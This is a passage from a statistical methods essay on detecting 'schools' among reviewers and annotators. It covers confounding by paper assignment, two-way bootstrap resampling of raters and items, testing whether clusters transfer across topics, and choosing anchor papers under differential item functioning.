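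Verdicts alone may not explain why someone changed. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They could have been tired, or they could have worked out what mattered to them. Journal reviews include written arguments, so an editor can check whether a changed verdict comes with a new reason.

### When raters choose their own papers

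The example pool assigns papers at random, but real reviewers usually take papers in their specialty. Suppose 12 theorists each judge 15 of 30 theory papers, and 12 experimentalists each judge 15 of 30 experimental papers. Suppose also that there are no schools and everyone follows a common standard 80% of the time. On average, two theorists share 7.5 papers and agree on 68% of them. A theorist and an experimentalist share no papers, so we can't estimate how often they would agree.

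How the analyst handles these missing comparisons can create clusters. Belay and colleagues compared annotators only on shared texts, so their method would need a made-up value for a pair with no texts in common. If the analyst assumes chance agreement, kappa is 0 between specialties and 0.36 within them, and k-means would split the pool by specialty. Filling the gaps in the table has a similar effect. If approvals count as 1, rejections as −1 and gaps as 0, the average squared distance is 24.6 within a specialty and 30 between specialties.

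Two clusters that reflect only which papers each rater was assigned would probably still appear after resampling the raters, because each resampled rater keeps the same set of papers. Comparing the rating table with shuffled versions would expose the problem, because shuffling leaves the assignment unchanged and the same two clusters would appear in the shuffled tables.

A latent class model ignores empty cells, but it cannot link the specialties. Suppose the theorists and the experimentalists each divide into two equally large schools. The model fits equally well with either pairing of the theory schools with the experimental schools, and more ratings within each specialty would not show which pairing is right.

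Researchers who study legislatures face the same problem when politicians never voted on the same bills. *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* (2022) describes linking these politicians through "bridge actors" with voting records in common. In the example pool, each rater could judge ten papers from their own specialty and five from the other. A theorist and an experimentalist would then share 3.3 papers on average, close to the 3.75 under random assignment, but raters might be less reliable on the five papers outside their specialty.

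Partial confounding is harder to notice. In *Exposía* (2026), 12 junior and senior instructors graded students' research proposals. Junior instructors gave most of the grades during the semester, and senior instructors gave most of those afterwards. A difference between the two groups could therefore reflect seniority, timing or both.

### Resampling items as well as raters

The usual bootstrap draws new raters but keeps the items fixed, so it cannot show whether the clusters depend on a few papers. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analysed a method that resamples both. For the example pool:

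1. Draw 24 raters with replacement.
2. Independently draw 60 items with replacement.
3. Keep the ratings where a drawn rater and a drawn item meet. If the rater was drawn twice and the item three times, the rating counts six times. Empty cells stay empty.
4. Cluster the new table and compare the result with the original partition.

Owen tested the method on a simple average, on the principle that a bootstrap that fails there cannot be trusted for anything more complicated. The true variance of the average rating is

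variance = (νₐσₐ² + νᵦσᵦ² + σₑ²) / N

N is the number of ratings, and σₐ², σᵦ² and σₑ² are the variances due to raters, items and everything else. νₐ and νᵦ measure how many ratings typically share a rater or an item. In the example pool, νₐ is 15 and νᵦ is about 6.75. Drawing single ratings at random in effect replaces both with 1, while the pigeonhole bootstrap adds 2 to each and triples σₑ².

Suppose that the schools are strong and raters' approval rates vary with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The standard error of the pool's overall approval rate is then roughly:

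| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Resampling single ratings | 2.6 points |
| Resampling raters only | 3.2 points |
| True value | 4.2 points |
| Resampling raters and items | 5.6 points |

McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap is exact for data of this kind. Owen considers the pigeonhole bootstrap only slightly conservative when νₐ and νᵦ are much larger than 2 and random error does not dominate. Small expert pools may not meet these conditions, and in this example the bootstrap standard error is a third too large.

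A resample would contain, on average, 38 different papers and only 41% of the original ratings, so the clusters might disappear simply because so few ratings remain. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method works in large tables for averages and other smooth quantities, but a partition is not smooth, because one changed verdict can move a rater to another cluster.

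If the main question is whether the same people would divide the same way over similar papers, an analyst can resample the items and keep all 24 raters. This prevents small schools from dropping out, and each rater keeps about 9.5 of their 15 ratings.

Q methodologists avoid resampling statements, and Zabala and Pascual give two reasons. Each person ranks the statements against one another, so a score loses its meaning if some of the others are removed. Fitting an incomplete set of statements to the full grid of scores would also exaggerate the variability. Neither reason applies to separate ratings, because a verdict on one paper does not depend on whether another paper stays in the table. Both would apply if the journal asked reviewers to rank a common set of papers, and the first would also apply if it set a quota on approvals.

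Resampling items also assumes that future papers will resemble past ones. If all 60 papers are theoretical, no resample will ever contain an experiment.

### Clusters found on one topic and tested on another

To test whether clusters carry over between topics, an analyst can cluster the raters once on theory papers and once on experiments, then compare the two partitions. The result means little without a baseline, because two random halves of the same papers would also give different partitions. In the example pool, each rater rates an average of only 3.75 contested papers per half. Even if the analyst knew the schools' verdicts, about five of the 24 raters would change clusters between random halves with strong schools, giving an adjusted Rand index of about 0.37. With weak schools, about ten would change, and the index would be about 0.03.

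The analyst should repeat the comparison on many random halves of the items and check whether the split by topic scores lower than almost all of them. When the schools are weak, this test is nearly useless because random halves already score close to zero.

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to this question:

- Belay and colleagues formed clusters separately for each dataset, so they did not test whether annotators who agree about sentiment also agree about hate speech.
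- *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that two clusters kept 60% of the usable information about raters in one dataset and 51% in another, but clustering worked less well elsewhere.
- *Who and What?* (2026) found only one influence on annotators' disagreement that held across its datasets, and urges caution about applying findings from one set of annotators and tasks to another.
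- *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) used a summary of a person's preferences from one domain, such as recommendations, to personalise another, such as dialogue. It worked better than the alternatives, which suggests that some individual preferences carry over.

None of these studies grouped raters by their ratings on one topic and then checked whether the same people divided the same way on another. A journal could test this by clustering reviewers on their ratings of theory papers and using the clusters to predict their verdicts on experimental papers, with random clusters as a control.

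If the clusters do not carry over to the new items, the analyst can let each rater's position vary by topic. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) does this for members of the US Congress, some of whom vote further left or right than usual on particular issues. But with 24 raters and five topics, the analyst would have to estimate up to 120 extra parameters from the same 360 ratings. Lauderdale and Clark warn that small panels provide too little information for elaborate maps of opinion. For example, three published two-dimensional maps of the Supreme Court place the justices in very different positions.

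### Anchor papers

Raters' positions in different years are comparable only if something stays fixed. Exam designers use anchor items, which are questions they assume work the same way for every group. A journal could have reviewers judge the same few papers each year. An anchor fails if two groups that are equally lenient overall approve it at different rates. Psychologists call this differential item functioning.

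Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give an example of a bad anchor. Two groups judge five papers, and the numbers below are the differences between the groups in the log-odds of approval, after allowing for general leniency:

| Paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Estimate with paper 5 as the anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

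Using paper 5 as the anchor forces its difference to zero. The second group's estimated leniency then rises to compensate, and the three fair papers appear biased against that group. Both sets of numbers predict exactly the same ratings, so the mistake cannot be detected from the data.

One remedy is to assume that most papers work the same way for both groups and set the median difference to zero. In the example pool, strong schools differ by 2.77 on each contested paper. If only ten of 60 papers are contested, the median difference is zero and the method gives the right answer. If 30 are contested and the same school approves all of them, any value from 0 to 2.77 is a valid median, so the analyst cannot tell how much of the gap comes from general leniency and how much from the particular papers.

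When the clusters are latent, the analyst needs to know the groups to find rated papers that work differently between them, but also needs papers that work the same way in every group to find the groups. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (Wallin, Chen and Moustaki, 2023) estimates both together by assuming that few items work differently between groups. Wallin and Huang point out that if every item works the same way in all clusters, the model is indistinguishable from a single group whose members vary along a scale. Evidence for separate schools would therefore have to come from papers on which the clusters differ more than their overall positions on that scale predict.

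Six reviews of one paper are too few to show that two clusters of raters judge it differently. Even if all three reviewers from one cluster approved the paper and all three from the other rejected it, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.10. If all 24 raters judged the paper, and 10 of 12 in one cluster approved it compared with 2 of 12 in the other, the p-value would be about 0.003. That would pass a standard correction for testing six anchor papers but not for testing all 60. The analyst would also have to form the clusters from other papers, because clusters formed from these verdicts would necessarily differ on them.
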